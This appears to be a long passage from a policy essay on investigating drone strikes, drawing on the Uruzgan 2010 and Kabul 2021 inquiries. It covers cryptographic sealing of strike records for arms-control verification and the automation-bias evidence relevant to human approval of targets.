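The American inquiry into an attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan is the best public example of reconstructing a decision from such records. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for more than three hours while American special forces searched the village of Khod. Two Army helicopters then attacked the vehicles. More than 30 civilians were inside, and up to 23 of them died, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

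The American commander, General Stanley McChrystal, ordered the inquiry within hours of hearing about the civilian deaths and gave the investigating officer, Major General Timothy McHale, 20 questions. McHale's team flew to Kandahar the next day and took sworn statements, some by telephone from the United States. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, part of a long essay based on the investigation file, describes these procedures. The standard of proof was a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a finding had to be more likely true than not. The team's central document was a 75-page transcript of what the crew said to one another over the intercom and to the air controller in Afghanistan over the radio. The Los Angeles Times obtained a version under the Freedom of Information Act and introduces it in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011).

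The team learned most from the transcript when they compared it with the chat. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the Predator's video and typed what they saw to the crew. The pilot then relayed information to the controller, who was with the ground force commander, the Army captain responsible for deciding on an airstrike. At 05:38 the screeners reported two children beside one of the vehicles. The pilot passed this on as "two possible children". Shortly after 07:10 the lead screener wrote that the vehicles were too far from American forces to be outflanking them. The crew dismissed this, and nobody told the controller. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* follows these exchanges almost minute by minute.

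One of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages in which the crew seemed inclined to confirm a good target, and 13 in which it had altered the screeners' assessments accordingly. The crew's commanding officer objected that the bias was confined to the intercom and did not affect what the pilot told the controller, and that the controller had been eager for a strike from the start. The point about the controller's eagerness has some merit. But the screener's warning never reached the controller, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bias did not affect what the pilot told him.

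The chat is slightly less reliable as evidence than it looks. An intelligence sergeant at another headquarters read the messages aloud to the inquiry from a printout. None of the messages he read contained the word "possible", though he maintained that the screeners had been calling the children "possible" all along. Investigators should ask for the original file and find out who was typing. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale was surprised to learn that a civilian employed by the contractor SAIC had overseen the screeners.

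The records and interviews established who decided to attack. A colonel at Bagram had pressed for a strike because he mistakenly thought the vehicles were approaching Khod. They were about 5.5 km from Khod when the Americans first saw them and about 15 km away when the helicopters fired. An icon in the corner of the video showed their direction, and when an investigator pointed it out, the colonel admitted that he had missed it. The lawyer at the Kandahar headquarters saw no hostile act or intent, and the staff there agreed instead to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The ground force commander did not know about this plan and cleared the attack himself because he believed insurgents were surrounding his men.

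The investigators could not establish whether anyone above the commander knew about the strike in time to stop it. The mission log at Kandahar has no entries for two hours after 05:36, and the surviving transcripts of the ground force's reports end at 06:50. The commander insisted that he had reported his intention to strike between 08:20 and 08:30. The officer on duty at Kandahar insisted that his headquarters would have stopped the attack if it had received such a report. The investigators also could not establish whether the commander still believed that a senior Taliban leader was in the convoy. His controller testified that he did, but the commander denied it. If he did believe this, he needed higher approval for the strike.

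A log can also accurately record a mistaken report. The ground force commander had asked for aircraft in case fighting broke out. At the helicopters' base, the duty officer logged a request to support troops already in contact with the enemy, and the pilots took off believing that a small American team was about to be overrun. The entry is good evidence of what the duty officer heard, but not of what was happening at Khod.

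McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two. He could only ask the Air Force to investigate its own crew, which the Army's report had faulted for "inaccurate and unprofessional" work. The essay warns that critics who rely on the transcript tend to hold the Predator crew mostly or entirely responsible. This seems right, and it applies to any investigation. The people whose microphones were on left the fullest record, but the captain who made the decision is recorded mainly through his controller's radio calls and his own later statements to investigators.

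### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports had warned of another attack involving a car of that make and colour. The missile killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other people. Seven of the dead were children.

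At least two military investigations followed. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, completed the first in about a week and a half. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then led another. His team did not rely on the earlier reviews and interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved in the strike, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). It also reviewed the strike team's communications and the data and intelligence available to that team, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

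The video gave investigators a precise timeline, which General Kenneth McKenzie went through at a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). At 08:52 the Corolla reached a compound that the Americans associated with Islamic State. Reapers followed it all day as men got in and out and moved bags and jugs. It backed into the courtyard at 16:51, and the missile hit it at 16:53. People undoubtedly selected this car, and the video shows what they were watching as they did so.

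Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, found from 66 pages of the first investigation that analysts had concluded a package was explosive because of its size and the careful way men handled it. The New York Times established from other video and from interviews with Ahmadi's family and co-workers that he had in fact been collecting a laptop, driving colleagues to and from work and loading water to take home. The drone's recording shows men loading objects into a car, and everything else came from the analysts' interpretation.

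A recording can also show more than the crew noticed. The strike team reported two adult men in the courtyard. Two to three hours later, analysts who had gone through the footage frame by frame concluded that the missile had killed three children. Said's team found that at least one child was visible two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time. Even afterwards, he said, the child was not "100 percent obvious". Trees and a roof overhang also limited the view, according to Airwars (2023), which tracks civilian casualties.

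Airwars describes an even clearer case from Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015. During targeting, a person appeared to be dragging "an unknown heavy object." When reviewers watched the footage on a 62-inch high-definition screen, they saw that the object was a smaller person. This was a child, whom the strike killed. An investigator who watches a recording on a better screen, can pause it, and knows the outcome does not see what the operator saw. Investigators should watch the footage at normal speed, at the size and quality the crew had, before deciding what the crew must have known.

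The strike team did not control all the relevant records. A CIA drone was also following the car and observed children, possibly inside it, moments before impact. The first investigation mentions an additional drone outside military control but does not specify what it observed. Within the military, the support teams could give the strike team context only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. An investigator should therefore ask which other aircraft and agencies were watching, and request their records separately.

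Said found no violation of the law and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. The public can't check much of this because his full report is classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified. The fact sheet on Said's findings does not name the person who authorised the strike. The military released the video in January 2022, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike* (2022). The New York Times sued to get the 66 pages and published its account of them a year after the video's release.

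The documents also contradicted the military's first account. Later on the day of the strike, Central Command announced that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. But several officials and members of the strike team said in sworn statements that they had learned within 20 minutes of the explosion that analysts could see possible civilian casualties on the video.

### What each trace proves

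The table lists the main traces. Armed forces seldom publish how long they keep them, and practice probably varies between units, so the last column shows what determines whether each trace survives. The investigator should ask for the local retention rule and immediately send a written request to preserve the record.

| Trace | What it proves | What it leaves open | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
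|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a large drone | What the camera showed, where and when | Whether anyone noticed it, and who chose the target | The crew's unit, and often analysts and headquarters that received the same pictures | Until routine deletion, unless somebody saves it for an inquiry |
| Intercom and radio recordings | What the crew, the controller and others said, and in what order | What people knew but did not say, and anything said off the radio | The crew's unit, sometimes the ground force | Until routine deletion, and some calls are never recorded |
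| Chat | What analysts told the crew, and when | Who was typing, and whether anybody read it or passed it on | Every unit in the chat room, if it saves the log | Until somebody clears the log; a printout may outlast the file |
| Commands and telemetry | That a command left the station and the weapon responded | Which person gave the command, and why | The operator's unit, perhaps the manufacturer | Until deletion on the ground; on board, only if the aircraft survives |
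| Logs of handovers and lost links | Which station had control, and whether live control was possible | Whether the crew used it | Both control stations | Until routine deletion |
| Clearance entries and headquarters logs | When the headquarters learned of the attack or approved it | Whether the entry is true, and what the staff left out | The headquarters | Usually longer than video, because text takes little space |
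| Casualty assessment | What the operating force later concluded, and from which evidence | Anything its sources missed | The operating force | Often years, though secrecy may keep it from outsiders |
| Goggles or ground-station recording | What the pilot saw until the link broke, and sometimes the target the pilot marked | The last seconds, and why the drone hit what it hit | The pilot or the unit | Until somebody reuses the card or loses it |
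| Small unit's flight log | Which pilot and drone the unit says it sent, and when | Whether the entry is honest | The unit | Until the unit discards it, or loses it in the fighting |
| Video submitted for points | That an object was hit, and roughly how badly | Who selected it, and all the strikes nobody submitted | The scheme's administrators and the unit | Depends on the administrators |
| Data stored on a small drone | Its software, settings and mode | Often nothing, if readable | Whoever finds the wreck | Usually until impact |

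### Reading a gap in the records

One of these traces may be missing because no person took the step it would record, but also because somebody forgot to press record, a card was full, a clerk deleted a file on schedule, or a ministry is refusing to hand it over. Nobody suggests that software ordered the Uruzgan attack, yet the log stopped for two hours. The officer who kept it had been in the post for three weeks and had received little training.

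Even large bureaucracies often keep poor files. After a recommendation by the Department of Defense Inspector General (2021), the American-led coalition against Islamic State reviewed its files on every allegation of civilian casualties it had received over sixteen months, and had to take corrective action.

The significance of a missing recording depends on how often piloted strikes also lack one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of piloted first-person-view strikes on some front leave no goggles recording, that autonomous strikes never leave one, and that 1 per cent of strikes there are autonomous. Out of 1,000 strikes, 10 are autonomous and have no recording, while 990 × 0.3 = 297 are piloted and have no recording. The chance that a strike without a recording was autonomous is therefore 10 ÷ 307, or about 3 per cent, which is roughly three times the chance for any strike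 on that front but still low.

For a Reaper, the same reasoning can give a very different answer. Suppose the video, voice recordings and command log are all missing, and that each is lost in 5 per cent of piloted strikes. If the losses are independent, all three disappear together in only 0.0125 per cent of piloted strikes, or one in 8,000. Starting from the same one in a hundred, the chance that the strike was autonomous is now nearly 99 per cent. But if all three were on one server, and such servers fail in 2 per cent of cases, the chance falls to about a third. The investigator should therefore find out whether the gaps have a common cause before drawing any conclusion from them. The best check is to look for copies held elsewhere, because a server failure in Nevada would not erase the screeners' chat in Florida.

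Deliberate withholding is also a common cause of missing records, and it isn't specific evidence of autonomy. A unit whose pilot knowingly attacked an ambulance has at least as much reason to withhold the video as one whose software attacked it. If a unit has complete records for forty strikes in a month and none for the one under investigation, it is probably hiding something, but the gap doesn't show whether that is autonomous targeting or a pilot's crime.

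An investigator therefore needs positive evidence to conclude that a drone chose its target autonomously, such as a mission file that contains only a search area and a list of target types, or an intact command log that shows no operator selecting a target. Such a log is much stronger evidence than a missing one, provided the investigator has checked that the same system recorded commands on other flights. Without evidence of this kind, the investigator can report only that the operator has not shown that a person chose the target.

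## Securing strike records so that they can be checked later

Even a complete set of records proves little if the operating state has had months to edit it. In the scheme Gubrud and Altmann sketched in 2013, the state would deposit a short code, called a hash, for each engagement record soon after the strike. The hash reveals nothing about the video, but anyone who later receives the record can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. In 2024, Altmann listed building and testing the equipment, and systematically studying how states might cheat, as work still to be done.

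### From the console to the treaty body

The scheme has six steps, and each one proves something different:

1. The console records the engagement. The record holds the video and other data that the operator saw, the commands, and a second video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also holds codes for the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps stored in physical keys without which the weapon will not work. This step shows what was on the screen and what command somebody gave.
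2. A glass box on the console calculates the hash and stores it with the time of the engagement command. Gubrud and Altmann call the pair a "use of force identifier". They call the box "glass" because its hardware and software are public. From now on, nobody can change the record without breaking the match.
3. A second glass box, on the weapon, notes when the missile left or the gun fired, and stores a hash of the weapon's own data. This fixes the time of the shot independently of the console.
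4. The console sends its identifier to the weapon over the ordinary link, immediately after the engagement. If inspectors later find it in the weapon's box, the console and the weapon were in contact at the time.
5. The treaty body collects the hashes. Its inspectors download them on periodic visits and check that the boxes work. Altmann would also let a state gather them on a national server, for the treaty body to fetch over a secure channel. Once the treaty body has a hash, the state can no longer replace a record and its hash together.
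6. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the treaty body asks for some of the original records and recalculates their hashes. A match proves that the record is the one the box sealed. Only then do investigators examine whether a person selected the target.

States would have to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body. Gubrud and Altmann also suggest a standard for the console. If there were any doubt about which target the operator meant, the operator would have to select it with one unmistakable movement and start the engagement with another, so the record would contain two separate commands.

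Verdiesen's framework for the oversight of autonomous weapons also uses the term "glass box", but for a method that does not involve a recorder. The method turns an abstract value into requirements that people can check by observing a system's inputs and outputs.

### How a hash exposes an altered frame

In a simplified example, a recording has three frames, represented by the numbers 5120, 5133 and 5147. Each number could be the total brightness of the frame's pixels. We multiply the first number by 31, add the second and keep the last four digits. We then do the same with that result and the third number.

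- 5120 × 31 + 5133 = 163,853, which leaves 3853
- 3853 × 31 + 5147 = 124,590, which leaves 4590

The hash is 4590. If somebody brightens one pixel in the second frame by a single step, its number becomes 5134, and the hash changes to 4621.

A forger could beat this toy hash by darkening the third frame by 31, which brings the hash back to 4590. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody can find such a correction. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns any file into 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes those characters to ef537f25. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, give the usual estimate that finding a second file to match a given n-bit hash takes about 2^n attempts, or about 2^256 for SHA-256.

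A cheat might instead prepare two records with the same hash, seal one and later show the other. This takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts, which is still infeasible for SHA-256, but mathematicians sometimes find shortcuts. Researchers used one to produce two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest combining several functions, so that a forger has to defeat all of them.

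*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies this idea to two governments that suspect hidden weaknesses in each other's standards. The proposed system hashes each item with both an American function and a Russian one and joins the results.

The treaty body can check a single hash of a whole recording only if it has the whole recording. Philippe and colleagues instead use a tree of hashes in the system they designed for North Korea's nuclear sites. For video, a program would hash each frame, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remained. A 30-second recording at 25 frames per second has 750 frames, which makes a tree of ten levels. To prove that one frame belongs to the recording, the state hands over that frame and ten hashes, and can keep the other 749 frames secret.

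### Proving that the command came before the shot

Suppose the console's box records an engagement command at 14:03:07.412 and the weapon's box records the release at 14:03:08.950, which is 1.538 seconds later. If each clock may be wrong by up to a second in either direction, the two clocks can disagree by up to 2 seconds, and the release could have come as much as 0.462 seconds before the command. These records therefore do not prove that the command came first. To prove that, each clock would have to be accurate to within 0.769 seconds, half the recorded gap.

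That is not hard on a short flight. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day. If a crew sets both clocks correctly at take-off, they stay accurate enough for more than ten hours, even if they drift in opposite directions. A Reaper can fly for longer than that, so its boxes would need to correct their clocks in flight. They would normally use satellite navigation signals, which an enemy may be jamming.

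The identifier that the console sends to the weapon can solve this problem if it arrives before the release. The weapon's box can then time both events on one clock, recording, for example, the identifier's arrival at 14:03:08.300 and the release at 14:03:08.950. The identifier is a hash of a record that contains the command, so the console could not have calculated it until somebody had given the command. The command therefore came before the release, however wrong the clock is. Gubrud and Altmann propose that the console send the identifier just after the engagement, but it would be better to send it with the command.

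Even proof that the pilot's command came before the shot does not show that the command caused it. The software might already have been set to fire a second and a half later, whatever the pilot did. Investigators would need the weapon's own data to rule this out, which is a good reason for the weapon's box to seal those data too.

### Records that were false or incomplete from the start

The hash of a faked video is just as valid as the hash of a real one. Perry acknowledges that any such system depends on accurate data. The paper argues that the American and Russian warhead inventories are probably accurate, because a false entry could lead to a lost warhead and because foreign intelligence could expose a second set of records. An army risks much less by making a false entry about a drone that has already exploded.

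The scheme can, however, shorten the time a state has to fake a record. In the system Philippe and colleagues propose, each entry includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that the state made the entry after receiving the number. A treaty body could send every console a new number each morning. If a record contains Tuesday's number and its hash arrives on Tuesday evening, the state must have sealed the record between those two times.

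If inspectors collect the hashes only every three months, the state has three months to try to tamper with the box. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with rules for large AI systems, warns that tamper-proof chips face major technical challenges. Frequent remote collection therefore seems safer than relying on the box to resist tampering between visits.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes chips that sign a certificate stating which AI model produced a given output from a given input, and notes that a limited version already exists. If someone adapted such a chip for drones, a drone in flight could send home a certificate showing which targeting program it was running. Inspections before use cannot show this, so the certificate would fill that gap, provided the state could not tamper with the chip.

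A state could also delete the entry for an embarrassing engagement from the console's box before anyone collects the hashes. Perry guards against this by including the previous entry's hash in each entry. If entry 118 contains the hash of entry 117, removing 117 leaves a visible gap.

Gubrud and Altmann would seal only the data from immediately before and during the selection and engagement commands. That period seems too short, since the mistake behind the Kabul strike developed over eight hours of surveillance. A full day of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 54 gigabytes, so there is little reason to seal less than the whole mission.

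A recorder at the console also captures only part of a decision. In the Uruzgan case, the video analysts, the ground force commander and the Kandahar headquarters would each have needed their own recorder.

### Drones that do not come back

A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box, so Altmann proposes that it send its data from before the attack to the control station, which would store the data and calculate both hashes. He adds that the detailed rules still need to be worked out. These rules matter because the small drones over Kherson and Zaporizhzhia were the kind that explode on their targets.

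This version lacks the independent record on the weapon. A state that controls the station therefore controls both sets of evidence, so comparing them proves much less. The time of impact has to come from another source, such as video from a second drone.

Jamming weakens the evidence further, because a small drone often loses its link just before it hits. The station still has the data it received earlier, so the sealed record shows whether a pilot had marked a target before the link failed, but not what the drone then hit.

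Perry describes a useful way to handle events that break the rules for a good reason. In one example, a blizzard delays a train carrying a Russian warhead beyond the permitted travel time. Russia flags the entry as exceptional and explains why, and the United States either accepts the explanation or takes it to a joint commission. A drone unit could flag a lost link in the same way, and the treaty body could track how often each unit does so. If one unit reports jamming in 60 per cent of its strikes while its neighbours on the same front report it in 10 per cent, that unit should have to explain the difference.

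### How many records to check

Gubrud suggested a quota of random inspections as well as inquiries into suspicious events. If a share p of the registered engagements breaks the rule, and the treaty body audits n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows how many audits give it a 95 per cent chance of doing so.

| Share of registered engagements that violate the rule | Audits needed |
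|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 2 per cent | 149 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the register is much larger than the sample. In a small register the treaty body needs slightly fewer audits. If 10 of 200 engagements are violations, 51 are enough. In a large register the size hardly matters, so the treaty body needs 59 audits whether an army carries out 10,000 or 100,000 strikes a year.

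Random audits are good at detecting a practice but will probably miss a single crime. If the treaty body audits 59 engagements out of 10,000, each strike has a 0.6 per cent chance of being chosen. Someone investigating the deaths at one filling station therefore needs the right to request the record of that strike. Altmann would allow such requests where there are doubts, for example if a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or if a swarm split into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control.

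The formula also depends on auditors recognising a violation when they see one. If they miss half, the 5 per cent effectively becomes 2.5 per cent, and they need 119 audits. More importantly, the violations must be in the register. If a state never registers its autonomous strikes, auditors could read every record in the register without finding one.

### Unregistered weapons and staged operators

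Registration helps even though a state that plans to break the rule has no reason to register the weapons it will use, because it gives inspectors a simpler offence to look for. If they find an armed drone missing from the register that should be there, the state has broken the treaty, whatever the drone's software does. Philippe and colleagues rely on the same logic for North Korea. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, North Korea would have to show that its sealed declaration included the site or accept a special inspection, so leaving sites out would be risky from the beginning.

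A treaty body could also audit the register by starting from strikes that witnesses, hospitals or online videos have documented and looking for the matching identifiers. If 10 per cent of a state's strikes are missing from the register, checking 29 documented strikes gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is missing. This figure assumes that the documented strikes are a fair sample of the state's strikes, and somebody must first establish that the drone in each case belonged to that state.

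Matching a record to a strike also requires more than the time, because an army that carries out 5,000 strikes a day averages three or four a minute. Gubrud mentioned that the sealed records might also tie a use of force to a place, and for small drones this looks necessary.

Large drones are few and expensive enough to register one by one. Small drones are harder to register because there are so many of them. Kallenborn reports that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones. A register of that size would contain many honest mistakes, and a few hundred deliberate omissions would be hard to tell from them. This is the scheme's most serious weakness, and it is greatest for small drones, which are the easiest to make autonomous.

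A state might instead register every record and seat someone at the console for show while software makes the decisions. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. The keys and the video of the operator's hands make staging laborious, because the state has to repeat it for every engagement, and anyone who takes part could later disclose it. Staged records also become less plausible in large numbers. If one operator's key authorises strikes from two consoles at the same moment, or ninety in an hour, that operator is not choosing the targets. A state could probably still stage human control convincingly for a modest number of strikes. The scheme also cannot detect when a genuine operator approves the software's suggestions by reflex.

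### Secrecy and cost

Armed forces are unlikely to welcome a request for their strike videos. Under the scheme they keep the videos, and Altmann expects the treaty body to ask for them only when they no longer matter to the fighting. The treaty body would not need source code or training data. Türkiye insisted in the UN talks that states should not have to share these. A tree of hashes would let a state reveal only a few frames. The treaty body should choose the frames, because otherwise the state will reveal the most flattering ones. In the system Perry describes, the challenging country similarly chooses the items.

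Every identifier in the treaty body's database includes a time, so a thief who broke in could learn when a force was busy and how often it fired. Gubrud and Altmann therefore go slightly too far when they say the thief would find only "strings of gibberish".

A hash can also reveal a very short entry. If the only secret in an entry is which of 200 pilots was flying, an enemy with a list of the pilots can hash all 200 names and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it, as Philippe and colleagues do, prevents this as long as the number stays secret. States could hide the times in the same way, but that would make it harder for the treaty body to match a documented strike to its identifier.

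Altmann considers the extra cost negligible beside that of developing and maintaining the weapons, since armed forces already record their attacks and hashing software is widely used. This is clearly right for a Reaper but less obvious for a cheap drone. A $50 recorder would add a tenth to the price of a $500 drone (both prices are invented), and a million recorders would cost $50 million. His version for drones that destroy themselves would avoid most of this cost, because the crew keeps and reuses the control station. The inspectors may well cost more than the recorders, particularly if they have to visit control stations near a front.

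### Starting without a treaty

The scheme depends on states agreeing to it. JURIST reports that at the November 2026 conference the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Both want more freedom to develop such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The history of arms control is also discouraging. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

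Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states go ahead without the others, as a group of states did with cluster munitions in 2007. Those states left the UN forum, which required consensus, set a two-year deadline and allowed votes. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, not including the United States, Russia or China. The Mine Ban Treaty is also a precedent for a rule that depends on who triggers the weapon. As Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) points out, the treaty forbids anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but does not apply to those that a soldier detonates by remote control.

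A treaty of this kind would let its members clear themselves of false accusations, but it would not cover several of the armies whose strikes most need checking. More modest measures may be the only option for those armies.

Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, states exchanged photographs of their weapon types, along with the gun calibre and weight of their tanks. Altmann proposes that states declare their armed drones in the same way and add each drone's size. Inspectors could learn from such a declaration what should be in the register, but it would contain nothing about any particular strike.

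Observers at a military exercise can count the consoles and crews, and see whether a unit that flies forty drones has enough people to choose forty targets. But the unit knows they are watching, and it can switch to autonomous targeting in war. Altmann would prefer the treaty body to carry out these visits itself, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does, rather than leave states to inspect one another.

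Sealed records provide evidence about a single strike, which declarations and exercise observation do not, and a state could begin keeping them without a treaty. Altmann suggests this as a confidence-building measure. The state would deposit hashes of its recordings with an intermediary that other states trust, and the intermediary would later confirm that a recording is the original. Fujimoto and Benz explain that such measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest these measures instead.

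The idea has some support in the UN talks. Brazil submitted a paper in 2025 on ethically driven robotics as a "building block" for confidence-building measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS encourages states to voluntarily exchange their practices for legal reviews of weapons. Adding sealed records to such an exchange would not be a large step. Even the United States could take part without giving up its preference for voluntary norms.

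The cryptography has advanced further than the diplomacy. The research centre behind the warhead system demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, and Perry has published the code. That system handles several updates a day, but a drone war would produce thousands a day, from consoles that may come under fire. Altmann proposes starting with simulations and then testing hardware with governments, as Britain and Norway did when they worked together on verifying nuclear disarmament.

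Under a voluntary scheme, the state must deposit a hash for every strike at the time, before anyone knows which strikes will cause trouble. If it deposits hashes only for the strikes it is proud of, the scheme proves very little. The American military released its video of the Kabul strike nearly five months afterwards. Had it deposited a hash of the video on the evening of the strike, an intermediary could have confirmed on its release that it had not been altered since. A state could still refuse to open a record, but it could no longer deny that the record existed.

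## Testing whether the human decision was a real one

When an officer at a headquarters approves a proposed target on a screen, the log shows a name, a time and a command. A sealed record can prove that the command is genuine, but the log would look much the same whether the officer had studied the target or pressed "approve" out of habit.

The US delegation to the UN talks recognised this problem in a 2018 working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It imagined an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but is "reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends, and so exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation was arguing against "human control" as a standard, and added that automation can improve judgement by giving operators more time to understand the wider situation.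 That may be true, but an investigator still has to find out whether a particular operator used the time that way.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on it among future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, each looked at ten pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds per picture. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right.

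The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022 as part of Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures appear to include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

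Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to count people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice pictures right, so most of them would have had no reason to change their answer.

Officers who approve targets may do worse than the cadets. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer working through a list of proposals usually sees the machine's answer first. But nobody's life depended on the cadets' answers, so they had less reason to be careful. The experiment also could not measure omissions, where a person misses something because the software did not flag it.

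What people believe about a system affects how closely they check it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. In the nine-country study, over-reliance was worst among people who knew a little about AI. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software may therefore produce fewer bad proposals while making officers less likely to catch the ones that remain.

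### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot can fire by itself in automatic mode or prompt an operator to approve a launch, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

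The United States concluded from studies of such accidents that operator error is often to blame, and that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent them. This is a little unfair to the Tornado's attackers, who seem to have done roughly what they were trained to do. An investigator should therefore read the course material as well as the operators' certificates.

### Seven tests

The table lists tests that an investigator can apply to an approval, and the ways in which each can give a false impression.

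| Test | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time between proposal and approval | When the proposal appeared, when the officer opened it and when the officer approved it | The officer may have studied the target the day before, or left the file open while doing something else |
| Information apart from the machine's label | What the screen showed, and which images, video and reports the officer opened | People open files without reading them, and several files may repeat one mistake |
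| Share of proposals refused | Every proposal, including refused ones, with reasons | A low share may mean good proposals or no scrutiny |
| Approvals per shift | Rosters, log-ins, breaks and the number of reviewers | Many approvals may concern one site, and colleagues may share a log-in |
| Power to abort | Time left before impact, tests of the stop command, and who had authority to use it | A working command is no use if nobody was watching, while one that nobody has ever used may never have been necessary |
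| Training | Course material, and results from exercises that included wrong proposals | A certificate may prove only attendance, and a course may teach people to trust the system |
| Interface design | The software version in use that day, and the steps needed to approve and to refuse | A good design does not prove that anyone used it well |

The American directive on autonomy in weapons requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet these requirements and still let an officer approve a strike with one click but require a written explanation to refuse one. After a few hours of work, that difference in effort could affect the officer's decisions more than anything in the manual.

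A 2019 strike in Syria shows why the information test is needed. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Pentagon's Maven software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Detecting the vehicle did not establish that the people in it were enemies, so an investigator would need to know what the commander learned about it between the detection and the order to attack.

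### A worked example: 120 approvals in six hours

Suppose a log shows that one officer approved 120 proposed targets in a six-hour shift. The officer spent an average of at most three minutes on each (360 minutes ÷ 120 targets). If breaks and briefings took an hour, the average falls to two and a half minutes.

Before calling that too little, the investigator needs to know what the 120 approvals covered. If they covered twelve aim points at each of ten airfields, the officer had half an hour per airfield. If other people had spent a week on each target and the officer only had to confirm that nothing had changed, three minutes with a fresh image might be enough. Three minutes would be far too little if the officer was the first person to ask whether a house contained a weapons store or a family.

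The average can also hide rushed decisions. The officer might have approved 100 targets in the first hour, at 36 seconds each, and spent 15 minutes on each of the other 20. The variation in times is more informative than the average. An officer who takes 20 seconds over an isolated radar and ten minutes over a building beside a market is responding to the danger to civilians. If the officer takes 20 seconds over each, they are probably not taking that danger into account.

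Time is most useful for checking a specific claim. Suppose the officer says he watched the whole four-minute video for each of the 120 targets. That would have taken eight hours, but his shift lasted six. Unless he sped up the videos or watched several at once, the claim is false, and the investigator can say so without deciding how long a proper review should take.

### What a refusal rate means

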